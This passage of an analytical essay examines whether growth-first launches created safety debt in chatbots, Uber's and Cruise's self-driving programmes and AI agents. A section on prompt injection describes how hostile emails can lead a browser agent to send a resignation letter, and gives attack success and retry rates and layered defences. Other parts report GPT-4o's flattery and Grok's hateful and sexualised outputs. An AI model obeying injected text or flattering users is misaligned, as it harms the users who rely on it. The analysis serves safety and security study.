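The founders of Character.AI, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, built a chatbot at Google and left in 2021 after the company declined to release it to the public. Shazeer later said that large companies saw too much brand risk to launch anything fun. In a 2023 interview, he said Character.AI had started with companions because a company can launch an artificial friend very fast, since making things up is part of the entertainment. He said that anyone launching an artificial doctor must go slowly because false information matters there.

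This is nearly the line that Hoffman drew between consumer websites and medical devices, and it has the same weakness. Character.AI opened to the public in September 2022 and admitted users from the age of 13 in most countries. Teenagers talked to its characters for hours, and some talked about wanting to die. In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself after months of intense conversations with one of the characters. His mother sued that October, and the company announced new protections at about the same time, including a prompt that directs users who mention suicide to a helpline. The company introduced a separate model for teenagers in December 2024 and barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations in November 2025.

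That limit came more than three years after the public launch. The helpline prompt is the easiest of these measures to judge by the second part of the test, because a tester posing as an unhappy 15-year-old would have seen the need for it in an afternoon. Finding out whether months of companionship harm a teenager would have taken a proper study, which is more than an ordinary check, but a company that hasn't answered that question can still choose to admit only adults.

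Shazeer's remarks are unusually direct evidence of motive because a founder made them in public before anyone had sued. They show that the company chose its product partly because it could launch it quickly, but not that anyone there knew children were in danger and decided to wait. The families' lawsuits alleged something close to that, but the companies settled before a jury could rule on the claim.

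### Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs the chatbot Grok, which answers users in public on the social network X. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI apologised four days later and gave its explanation. A change to the code around the model, and not to the model itself, had brought back old instructions for about 16 hours. They told Grok not to fear offending people who were politically correct, and to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering. When extremists wrote to it, it replied in kind.

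The post-mortem explains specifically how the failure happened, and xAI fixed it quickly because it only had to remove some text. The post-mortem is less convincing in presenting the failure as a surprise. Two months earlier, Grok had inserted claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and promised to review such changes more strictly and to monitor Grok around the clock. Testing the July instructions on a few dozen hateful posts before release would have been an ordinary check, and xAI had more or less promised to do it.

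Around the start of 2026, X users discovered they could post a picture of a woman or child and ask Grok to undress the person in it. The results appeared publicly under the original photograph. xAI first restricted the feature to paying customers and, in mid-January, said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) lists nonconsensual images of adults and explicit images of children among the chatbot's known outputs. These images were among the gravest harms in any of these launches and the easiest to foresee, because apps that undress people in photographs had been a public scandal for years, and Grok's own video tool had drawn complaints in August 2025 for producing nude images of celebrities.

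Both episodes meet the first two parts of the test, the second almost indisputably. Growth-first doctrine still may not be the right explanation. Musk had advertised Grok as less restricted than its rivals, and telling it to ignore political correctness was a decision about how the product should behave. If xAI wanted a permissive chatbot, more time would not have made it safer. xAI may also have chosen permissiveness to win users, which would make market position the motive after all, but no public document shows how the company weighed this.

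### How far to trust each account

Post-mortems are the best source for dates and mechanisms, because only the company has the logs, but they are poor evidence about motive. Google's post-mortem described two faults in the tuning. It did not mention testing, but Brin did. Post-mortems are most believable where a company admits something it could have kept quiet, as OpenAI did about its testers. Even the explanation of a mechanism can be provisional. In the days after OpenAI's flattering update, one staff member blamed the instructions sent with each conversation and another blamed the handling of user feedback, according to statements collected in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*.

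The Microsoft executive's internal email about things that could be "fixed later" is valuable because it wasn't written for the public, but the published fragment doesn't mention a specific defect. Showing that someone left Sydney's rudeness in Bing on purpose would require a message that discusses the rudeness and includes a decision about it.

Former employees can describe how decisions were made, at least as seen from their own positions. Jan Leike, who had led work at OpenAI on controlling very advanced AI, resigned days after GPT-4o's launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He made the criticism under his own name, with a career to lose. The accusations against Google in Fox Business' *Former Google employee* are weaker because they come from a single anonymous source, who alleges that reviewers called the Bard chatbot unsafe and that a director changed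 their answers before passing them to senior management. Google told another outlet that no team with a say in approving the launch had recommended against it, but this does not rule out objections from people who had no say.

Court cases mix kinds of evidence that are easy to confuse. In Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in spring 2026, former safety employee Rosie Campbell testified under oath that the company had become less focused on research and more on products. OpenAI's side could question her. Musk's lawyer also contended that Altman had released another model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review. According to Piedmont Exedra, he asked an expert on nonprofit governance, who charged $1,500 an hour, to assume this was true. The expert said that a board could not accept such conduct, but his answer is not evidence that it happened. Axios pointed out during the trial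 that Musk also owns a competitor with a worse record.

The strongest evidence in these cases comes from facts that both sides accept. OpenAI and its critics agree that the catastrophe tests for GPT-4o took one week, but disagree about whether that was enough. Microsoft and its critics agree that people complained in India. The two sides rarely agree about what decision-makers intended.

### Known, untested or unforeseen

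| Defect | What the company had to go on before release | Category | Left open for speed or market position? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing's hostility in long chats | Complaints on its own forum; OpenAI's reported warning | Known, though perhaps not to those who decided | Probably |
| Gemini's false historical images | Little testing, by Brin's account | Untested | Probably |
| GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 | Experts' unease, and no test for it | Untested, with warning signs | Unclear |
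| Character.AI's effect on teenagers | No published evidence that it was safe | Untested | Probably |
| Grok's antisemitic posts | A similar failure two months earlier | Untested | No direct evidence |
| Grok's sexualised images | Years of abuse with similar tools | Known as a type of misuse | Unclear |
| The way GPT-4o's changes combined; Gemini's growing caution | Changes that had seemed sound | Surprise | No |

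In each case, the cause of the behaviour was what surprised the company. OpenAI had no particular reason to expect that its changes would combine to make the model flatter users, but it had strong reason to test for flattery, and a test would have caught the behaviour whatever the cause. A company that says it was surprised is often telling the truth about the mechanism, and its critics are also right that the behaviour was foreseeable.

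Most of the defects fall under "untested". A simple test would usually have found them, but nobody ran it. This doesn't fit well with critics' picture of growth-first executives who read a report of a danger and approve the release anyway. Bing comes closest, but even there, the people who decided to release it may never have seen the complaints. Nor does it fit well with defenders' claim that public use reveals what no test could. For these defects, companies couldn't follow Hoffman and Yeh's advice to choose which fires to leave burning, because they hadn't looked for them.

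### Startup doctrine, or a rival's launch?

Microsoft and Google were among the largest companies in the world when they rushed out their chatbots. Neither needed to grow quickly to survive, so blaming them for following advice written for start-ups seems odd at first.

The dates suggest that the companies were responding to a rival. Microsoft tested Sydney for two years without offering it to the American public, then launched the new Bing ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared. Some Microsoft employees were surprised at how quickly OpenAI had released ChatGPT. Google's responsible innovation reviewers would normally have spent months on a system like Bard, but the company reportedly pressed them to finish sooner. About 80,000 people helped test it. The former employee in Fox Business' account traces the shortcuts to a "code red" meeting about ChatGPT. Marcus thought that Microsoft had in turn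 forced Google to abandon its caution.

Fear of falling behind was not new at Microsoft. In 2019, Scott emailed Nadella and Bill Gates that competitors' progress in AI had made him "very, very worried", as Confino (2024) reported. The company responded by investing in OpenAI. It did not rush out a chatbot until more than three years later, when another company's popular product prompted it to.

Still, the two explanations overlap more than they conflict. Hoffman describes blitzscaling as a response to competition, so a company that rushes because a rival has moved may be doing what he advises. Bing's traffic rose by 15% at first, and people downloaded its mobile app 750,000 times in a week. But the incumbents lacked much of the strategy's benefit, because neither search engines nor chatbots have the strong network effects it relies on. Google also had something to lose by rushing, since its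 share price fell when Bard gave a wrong answer in a company demonstration.

The distinction doesn't affect the third part of the test, because defending a market position is as much a commercial reason as winning one. It matters more for deciding what to blame. If Microsoft hurried only because OpenAI had, persuading its executives to abandon growth-first doctrine would have changed little. Only a rule that also bound OpenAI would have slowed Microsoft down.

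Character.AI is a better example of the growth-first doctrine. It opened to the public two months before ChatGPT, so it was not responding to a popular rival. Its founders had left a company they thought was too cautious, chosen a product they could release quickly, and let 13-year-olds use it.

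## What crash investigations found at self-driving car companies

Outside investigators have examined crashes involving Uber's and Cruise's self-driving cars in far more detail than anyone has examined a chatbot launch. A self-driving car records what its sensors detected and how its software responded, so investigators don't have to rely on the company's account of how a crash happened. A federal agency investigating Uber read those records, interviewed staff and reviewed the company's safety policies. Cruise and its owner, General Motors (GM), hired a law firm that collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. The firm's conclusions are less independent because the companies hired it, but its report reproduces employees' messages with the times they were sent.

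### Uber in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running Uber's own driving software, with an operator at the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

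| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's classification | Software's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None, as she was outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Predicted that she would stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | About 44.8 | Vehicle, then alternating with unknown object | Predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | The same two predictions in turn |
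| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's lane | Registered an emergency and withheld braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Uber did not design its software to account for people who cross a road away from a marked crossing. The software could work out such a person's path from their movement only while it classified them as a pedestrian, and it never classified the woman crossing the road as one. Each time it changed her classification, it erased the record of where she had been, so it repeatedly treated her as a new object although she was walking steadily across the road.

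Uber had good reason to expect people to cross there. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators told the NTSB that they often met jaywalkers. Uber had trained operators to handle jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course, but had not prepared its software for them.

The braking rules made things worse. If avoiding a crash needed harder braking than the software's limit, the software waited one second for a false alarm to clear or the operator to take over. It did not warn the operator when that second began. If the crash was unavoidable after that second, the software slowed the car gently instead of braking hard to soften the impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car needed about 2.1 seconds to stop even at full braking, so no operator could have responded in time.

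Volvo had built emergency braking into the car, but Uber switched it off whenever Uber's own software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph before impact in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and Volvo had a reputation to protect, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got broadly similar results on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle.

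The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. But the NTSB also found that people are very poor at watching an automated system for failures, and that they get worse as the system gets more reliable. Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the video. Even so, it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in less than a year.

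Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to take notes. It told the NTSB that switching to a single operator let it run more cars and that a new tablet had made note-taking simpler. The NTSB concluded that the change increased the demands on the remaining operator and removed a safeguard. It also found that Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. It attributed Uber's contribution to the crash to this inadequate safety culture.

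### What Uber's staff had warned about

Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in testing operations at Uber's self-driving unit, emailed executives and lawyers about safety. He wrote that a car "was damaged nearly every other day in February" and that some backup drivers seemed poorly trained (Corbett, *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*, 2018). He proposed putting the second person back in each car (Leftlane News, *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident*, 2018). He also described an incident in which a car had driven on the pavement, and said that nobody had promptly investigated it (Smart Cities Dive).

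The NTSB's count seems milder, with 37 crashes and incidents over 18 months, including 33 in which another vehicle hit Uber's. But it covers only cars that were driving themselves, so Miller may have been counting damage that the NTSB left out. Uber also had only five days to act on the email. Its decision to remove the second operator is better evidence of how it weighed safety against mileage, because the company had five months to reconsider.

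Employees disagreed about why Uber had restricted emergency braking. Matousek and Bort's Business Insider article, *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term*, draws on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former members of the unit. The interviewees said managers feared that Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, would cancel the project, and wanted to impress him with a smooth demonstration ride around April 2018. In November 2017, a member of the product team set a target of one "bad experience" per ride for a demonstration at the end of 2018. Two days later, engineers announced that they were switching off hard braking and sharp swerves. The article reports that the wish to impress Khosrowshahi was part of the motive.

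The engineers' email said that sudden manoeuvres could endanger other drivers if the operator did not take over. Brad Templeton, a self-driving car consultant, partly supports them in *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* on 4brad, arguing that the software braked for false alarms too often for anyone to leave emergency braking on. But if the software was that immature, Uber had little reason to test it at 45 mph, at night, with one person on board. When Uber resumed testing that December, it put two people in each car and kept to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph. Those limits required no new technology, so Uber could have imposed them a year earlier.

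But they would have slowed the programme down, and Uber was in a hurry. It planned to launch a self-driving service in Arizona by December 2018, according to Fortune (2018). Its test cars took until September 2017 to cover their first million miles but passed two million by December 2017, according to CityLab (2018).

### Cruise's engineering fault

GM bought Cruise in 2016 and expected it to earn $1 billion in 2025 and $50 billion a year by 2030. Cruise started driverless rides in San Francisco in September 2021 and began charging for them in June 2022. It soon had permits for Phoenix and was considering Nashville, Japan and Dubai. GM told investors that Cruise aimed to deliver its services "as soon as possible", with safety as the "gating metric". In August 2023, California allowed Cruise to charge for rides all over San Francisco at any hour. About a week later, one of its cars collided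 with a fire engine, and Cruise agreed to the state's request to halve its fleet there.

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise car, and the Nissan driver fled. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed how Cruise handled the crash, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the Cruise car's data. Cruise (2024) filed both firms' reports with the California Public Utilities Commission.

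The woman landed in the car's lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her. Exponent calculated that the car would have had to start braking at that moment to avoid her, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. The software had tracked both the woman and the Nissan correctly, but did not account for a possible collision between them.

The worse failure came afterwards, when the stopped car drove forward about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph with the woman underneath. The software had wrongly registered a side collision, so it tried to pull over when it should have made an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, where pulling over was supposed to take it, but a map error kept the software from recognizing this. One of the car's cameras had the woman's legs in view throughout. The car finally stopped because one wheel was turning at a different rate from the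 others, which the software treated as a fault. Exponent thought that an alert human driver would have known something had happened and would not have driven on without looking.

### Cruise's failure to disclose it

By the morning of October 3, Cruise's leaders knew that the car had dragged the woman. At a lunchtime meeting, engineers and safety staff asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a quick fix. Chief executive Kyle Vogt and chief operating officer Gil West decided that the data did not justify it, given the cars' overall record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case".

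Cruise met regulators and city officials that day. Its staff planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself", and nobody volunteered that the car had dragged the woman. In three meetings, including those with the federal road safety agency and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. Cruise's first two written reports to the federal agency also left out the dragging. The company kept telling journalists that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, even hours after its press team knew this was untrue.

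The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and suspended Cruise's driverless permit on October 24. The DMV said in its order that Cruise's omission had made it harder to judge whether the cars were safe. Cruise then paused driverless service everywhere, and its chief executive resigned (OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024)).

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and found no proof that anyone had set out to deceive them. Smith (2024), a law professor, pointed out that GM was also the firm's client and that the report omits GM's internal discussions. The firm also did not interview the regulators. A year later, in a settlement with the Justice Department, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. This admission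 weakens the firm's finding on deception, at least for Cruise's written statements.

Cruise's silence about the dragging may have kept other people at risk, though it did not cause the woman's injuries. If the DMV had understood on October 3 that the car had dragged her, it could have acted three weeks sooner. In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars to change how they behave after a crash. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion, and cited the time and money needed to expand it and the strong competition. The crash had set Cruise back more than a year against its competitors, though it might not have survived anyway.

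### Waymo's record

Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, has by far the best evidence that driverless cars can be safer than human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven more than 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo reports that they had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury than human drivers would have had, or 841 fewer, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. That works out to about 185 injury crashes instead of about 1,025, or roughly 0.7 per million miles instead of 3.8.

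The method is fairly demanding. Waymo (2026) counts crashes regardless of who was at fault and compares its crash rate with that of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas. Waymo must also report crashes to federal authorities, so outsiders can check its crash data. But it does the analysis itself, and Hawkins notes in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates call its data incomplete. The cars also keep to urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), so the results may not hold elsewhere.

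Serious injuries are rare enough that chance can affect the results. *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) reports 45 fewer crashes, which implies that Waymo had about three where human drivers would have had 48. Luck may have lowered Waymo's count, but probably not by much. If its true average over that distance were nine crashes, it would have had three or fewer only about 2% of the time, and nine would still be about 80% fewer than human drivers would have had. Deaths are rarer still, at roughly one for every 80 million miles Americans drive, so 270 million miles is too few to compare death rates with any confidence.

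Waymo has had known defects too. It recalled its software twice in 2024, after two of its cars hit the same badly towed pickup truck and another hit a utility pole, and again in 2025 after cars ran into gates and chains. In December 2025 it issued another recall because its cars sometimes drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted about 20 cases since August, at least five of them after Waymo had changed its software to prevent them. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses were picking up and dropping off children, and Waymo declined. No child was hurt, but Waymo kept its service running with a known defect, much as Cruise had after October 3. The main differences are that the regulator knew about Waymo's defect and that Waymo had a far stronger safety record to weigh against it.

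### Slower growth, or something else

If patience explains Waymo's record, it was patience in the years before the company carried many passengers. Waymo (2023) announced its first million driverless miles in February 2023, 14 years after the project began. By that December it had driven 7.1 million, according to The Verge. Cruise had driven just over 5 million by the time of its crash, so the two companies were about the same size that autumn. Waymo's total then grew from 22.2 million miles in June 2024 to 12 times that two years later. It now drives about as far every nine days as Cruise had in its whole history.

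Those years required funding, but the amount spent doesn't clearly distinguish the companies. GM spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, and Uber's unit was spending at least $600 million a year. Confidence that the money would continue may have mattered more. Uber's managers thought they had months to prove themselves, while Waymo's owner, Alphabet, had paid for more than a decade of work that brought in little revenue.

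Sensor quality explains little about these two crashes. All three companies used cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Uber's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, and Cruise's camera had the woman's legs in view. In both cases, the software misinterpreted what the sensors had picked up.

Luck is harder to rule out, because Cruise's crash happened after another driver knocked a pedestrian into the car's path, and Waymo may not have met that situation in its first 5 million miles. Nobody outside Waymo knows what its 2023 software would have done. Luck matters much less over 270 million miles, so Waymo's current record is good evidence about its cars now, but poor evidence that they were better than Cruise's in October 2023.

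### What delay costs

Hoffman's point that delay also harms people is easier to test with driverless cars because figures exist for them. Waymo estimates that its fleet, driving 4 million miles a week, prevents about one serious-injury crash every eight days. At that rate, stopping the whole fleet for three months would allow about 11 such crashes, which is a strong argument against grounding it over a minor defect.

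By the same arithmetic, a young company has much less of an excuse for haste. Waymo's figures imply about one serious-injury crash avoided for every 5 million miles. Even if Cruise's cars had been as safe as Waymo's are now, all their driving up to October 2023 would have prevented about one such crash. An early delay matters more if the company goes on to run a large fleet, because three months lost in 2023 also means three months lost later, when the fleet would save many more people. Uber and Cruise didn't get that far, and their crashes delayed them far more than the precautions would have.

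Uber couldn't argue that its cars were safer than human drivers, because it had no evidence that they were. One of them killed someone within a few million miles, although a single death isn't enough to establish a fatality rate.

### Applying the test

The three parts of the test that apply at release can reasonably apply to Uber's prototype, because the people of Tempe shared the road with it even though it was not for sale. Uber's safety claim was that a single operator would catch whatever the software missed. Uber had little evidence for this claim and some against it, because it had caught operators using their phones. It also knew that people jaywalked on its routes. Its motive is clearest for removing the second operator, because Uber said this let it run more cars. Its motive for the braking rules is still disputed. Uber meets all three parts of the test, and the evidence is stronger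 than for any of the chatbot launches.

The Cruise case is less clear at launch. The claim that its cars would respond safely after hitting someone was wrong, and a competent team would surely ask what a car does with a person underneath it. But Quinn Emanuel did not review Cruise's safety processes, and the public version of Exponent's report is heavily redacted, so it isn't known what Cruise had tested. Its expansion plans show it was in a hurry, but not that anyone skipped this check to save time. From the afternoon of October 3, the first two parts are beyond doubt, because the company's leaders knew about the defect and kept the fleet running. They justified this by citing the cars' overall record. The desire to protect the expansion may have influenced them, but the published messages show it mainly in how they handled the press.

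### From cars to chatbots

Investigators examined these two companies because something had gone badly wrong, so the cases can't show how often haste leaves a similar safety gap. They do show how such a gap can develop without anyone deciding to accept a dangerous product. Uber had a reason for each safeguard it removed. The radars interfered, the software gave false alarms, and the tablet made a second person seem unnecessary. Each decision made Uber rely a little more on the operator, and nobody was responsible for assessing the combined effect.

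The finding about operators probably applies most directly to AI agents, because it concerns people more than cars. A company may let an agent delete files because the user has to approve each step. But a user who has approved 200 harmless steps is unlikely to read the next one carefully, and people will check the agent less carefully as it becomes more reliable.

Waymo's safety record is much harder to apply to chatbots. It depends on a count of miles, a legal duty to report crashes, and decades of data on how often human drivers hurt people. Chatbots have no comparable record of harm and no agreed human benchmark. Until both exist, a chatbot company that says delay would lead to deaths is in the position Uber was in during 2018, without the kind of evidence Waymo has today.

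## Whether postponed safety work gets harder to do

Uber could have put a second person back in each test car on any day in the five months before the Tempe crash. The gap put people in danger, but closing it would have cost about the same in March 2018 as in the previous autumn. The fourth part of the test for growth-first safety debt is whether a gap persisted while the exposure or the cost of closing it grew. Growth may increase the exposure without increasing the cost, and whether the cost also rises differs for prompt injection, users' attachment to GPT-4o, and security holes in applications that AI wrote.

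### Prompt injection

Prompt injection works because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text. If an email contains a sentence phrased as an instruction, a model summarising the email may follow it.

The weakness did little harm in early chatbots. The user typed nearly everything the model read, and the model could only reply, so someone who got around its instructions usually got nothing worse than an embarrassing answer. It became serious when companies built products that read strangers' text and act on it. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a test of the company's browser agent, which clicks and types in a browser as the user would. An automated attacker put an email with hostile instructions in the user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read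 the email and sent the chief executive a letter of resignation instead. A hijacked agent might also send money or delete files. Anthropic notes that any web page, advertisement or embedded document can carry such instructions.

Some invented figures show how the exposure can grow even as the model improves.

| | Chatbot | Agent that reads mail |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile texts it reads in a month | 10 | 1,000 |
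| Share that succeed | 50% | 4% |
| Average loss from each success | $1 | $500 |
| Expected loss in a month | $5 | $20,000 |

The agent resists attacks about 12 times as well as the chatbot, but its exposure is 4,000 times as large. This can happen without any new users, because the abilities the company added made an old weakness worth attacking.

OpenAI wrote in the same December 2025 post that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to online scams. Outside experts called the risk "a feature not a bug" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). Six months later, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a software security non-profit, still described it as an "unresolved problem" of generative AI's architecture (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). In ordinary software, a programmer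 can mark a customer's name as data so that the computer never runs it as a command. But a model has to understand an email to summarise it, and nobody has found a reliable way to make it understand a request without any chance of acting on it. OpenAI says that filters for hostile text don't usually catch the most developed attacks.

Even so, defences have improved greatly. In August 2025, 23.6% of attacks succeeded in Anthropic's 123 test cases against Claude's browser extension without safeguards (Willison, 2025). For the later Opus 5 model, the rate in browser tests was 3.7% without added safeguards and zero across 129 scenarios with them, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. One safeguard scans text before the model reads it and another blocks dangerous actions, so an attacker has to get past both.

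OpenAI's results are similar, but they differ by how the attack arrives. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks made directly through the chat but on 3.77% of those in content that agents process. Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) reports that the newer GPT-6 Sol had lowered the second rate to 2.87% by October. The remaining failures are concentrated in agents, the products that can do the most damage.

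A low failure rate protects users less than it seems to, because attackers can try again. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives that model's failure rate as 4.7% for a single strong attack, 33.6% after ten attempts and 63% after a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent chance, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time, so some targets evidently resist repeated attacks, though many don't. Opus 5 did far better, at 2.0% after 15 attempts. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% to 8.5%.

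A system that blocks every attack in a test may still be vulnerable. If one attack in a hundred worked, 129 independent attacks would all fail about 27% of the time. Discussing an experiment in which 6,000 attempts had failed, Willison (2026) accepted that training had made attacks much harder, but still advised against releasing any system in which a successful attack could cause irreversible damage.

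### Debt or unsolved science

Whether prompt injection is a debt depends on which safety claim is meant. When chatbots first appeared, no one could ensure that a model would never obey a stranger's instructions, and no one can today. A company that waited until it could ensure this would never have released an agent. This is therefore one of the gaps that need new science, and no one can calculate its principal.

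Engineers know how to support a more modest claim, that a stranger's email cannot make an agent send money without the user's agreement. They can give the agent fewer permissions, require approval for serious actions, and keep it logged out of accounts it doesn't need. A company that connects an agent to its customers' mail without such limits takes on safety debt it could have avoided, even though the underlying scientific problem is unsolved.

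OpenAI's agent asks for confirmation before it buys something or sends an email. The company also advises users to read those requests carefully, stay logged out where they can, and avoid broad instructions. This leaves part of the safety work to users, who are probably no better than Uber's operators at watching a system that seldom fails.

Growth has not made models harder to protect. Limiting agents has probably become harder, because customers arrange their work around an agent that acts by itself. Withdrawing its access to mail would still be quick, but it would now disrupt everyone who relies on it. That disruption is a plausible form of interest on safety debt, though no company has published a figure for it. The growth in exposure is much better established, although the OECD incident monitor's entry, *OpenAI Admits Ongoing Security Risks from Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI*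 (2025), classed OpenAI's statement as a hazard because the news reports described no actual harm.

### When users don't want the repair

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. It restored the model within 24 hours because so many paying customers objected, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that some had become attached to the model's complacent, people-pleasing style. These users had kept using GPT-4o after OpenAI withdrew the model's most flattering update in April 2025.

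GPT-4o's final retirement came on February 13, 2026, six months after the first attempt. OpenAI (2026) explained that users had asked for more time and said they preferred GPT-4o's warmth. The company used this feedback to design GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which gave people more control over how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounded. It retired GPT-4o once those changes were in place and only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

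*OpenAI Retires GPT-4o Model From ChatGPT Consumer App* estimates that this 0.1% came to about 800,000 people. In a product with 100,000 users, it would be 100 people, and a company could write to each of them. OpenAI faced a protest by paying customers, kept the old model in service for another half-year, and changed two successor models before it could finish retiring it. The engineering needed to switch the model off had hardly changed, but the correction was harder because a small minority of users was now hundreds of thousands of people.

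The number of users doesn't explain how strongly GPT-4o's users felt, because attachment also depends on how long people have used a product and what the company designed it to do. A small companion app could have the same trouble in proportion to its size, and Character.AI took more than three years to bar minors from open-ended conversations. Removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT did not end all use of it. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that outside developers could still reach the model through the company's API, and *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users began building their own versions.

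This episode is an imperfect example of safety debt because OpenAI did not present either withdrawal as a safety repair. In January 2026 it said that usage was low and that it wanted to concentrate on newer models. The episode therefore shows how hard it is to remove behaviour that people love, whether or not the behaviour is harmful. The correction may also have been incomplete, because OpenAI made the change acceptable partly by giving the new models more of the old one's warmth. A company can in principle keep warmth while removing flattery, but satisfied users are poor evidence that it has done so.

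Of the three cases, this one most clearly shows a large user base making a correction harder. Most of the added difficulty was commercial and social, so an estimate in engineer-months would not have included it.

### Applications that AI wrote

Many founders now build their first product by describing it to an AI model, which writes the code. Someone who can't program can launch a working application in a weekend and may not know whether it is secure.

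The security company Veracode gave more than 100 models 80 programming tasks for its *2025 GenAI Code Security Report*. Each task had a safe and an unsafe solution, and 45% of the results contained a known type of security flaw. Newer and larger models did no better than others. Veracode tested code straight from the models, so the figure doesn't measure how many flaws remain in finished products.

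In March 2025, Matt Palmer, a developer at the coding company Replit, and a colleague examined 1,645 finished applications built with Lovable, a rival tool that turns descriptions into websites. In 170 (about 10%), the rules on who could read the database were missing or inadequate, so strangers could read information such as names, email addresses and secret keys. They told Lovable at once. A month later Lovable added a security scan, but Palmer found that it checked whether an application had access rules, not whether they worked. He published the flaw at the end of May, more than two months after reporting it.

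*Archetypes for Organisational Safety*, by Marais and Leveson, describes an older version of that mistake. Operators of an Air Force system relied on a light to tell them that a relief valve had opened, but the light was wired to detect only power at the valve. One day the light came on although the valve had stayed shut, so the operator saw no reason to open the backup valve, and the system exploded.

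A flaw in a single application can be quick to fix even after it has exposed a lot of data. In January 2026 the security company Wiz found that strangers could read and change the database of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that had opened only a few days earlier. Its founder said he had not written any of its code. The database held about 1.5 million access tokens, which work like passwords, and 35,000 email addresses. Moltbook closed the hole within hours of Wiz's report.

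Growth does make repairs harder for the company that makes the building tool, much as Cunningham's metaphor describes. Before anyone has used the tool, its engineers only need to make new databases private by default. Later, that change protects only new applications. At a 10% failure rate, about 100 of the first 1,000 applications would still need repair, and 100,000 of the first million. Somebody has to check each old application without breaking it, and its owner may not understand the warning or may have forgotten that the application exists.

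A single application can also get harder to fix if its owner keeps building on weak code. Nord and colleagues attribute the tangled program in their example to schedule pressure and a lack of coding guidelines. They also warn that a first scan can produce thousands of results, which developers may dismiss as noise. Their examples come from ordinary software, but a founder who can't read code would have more trouble sorting the results.

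### How a gap comes to seem normal

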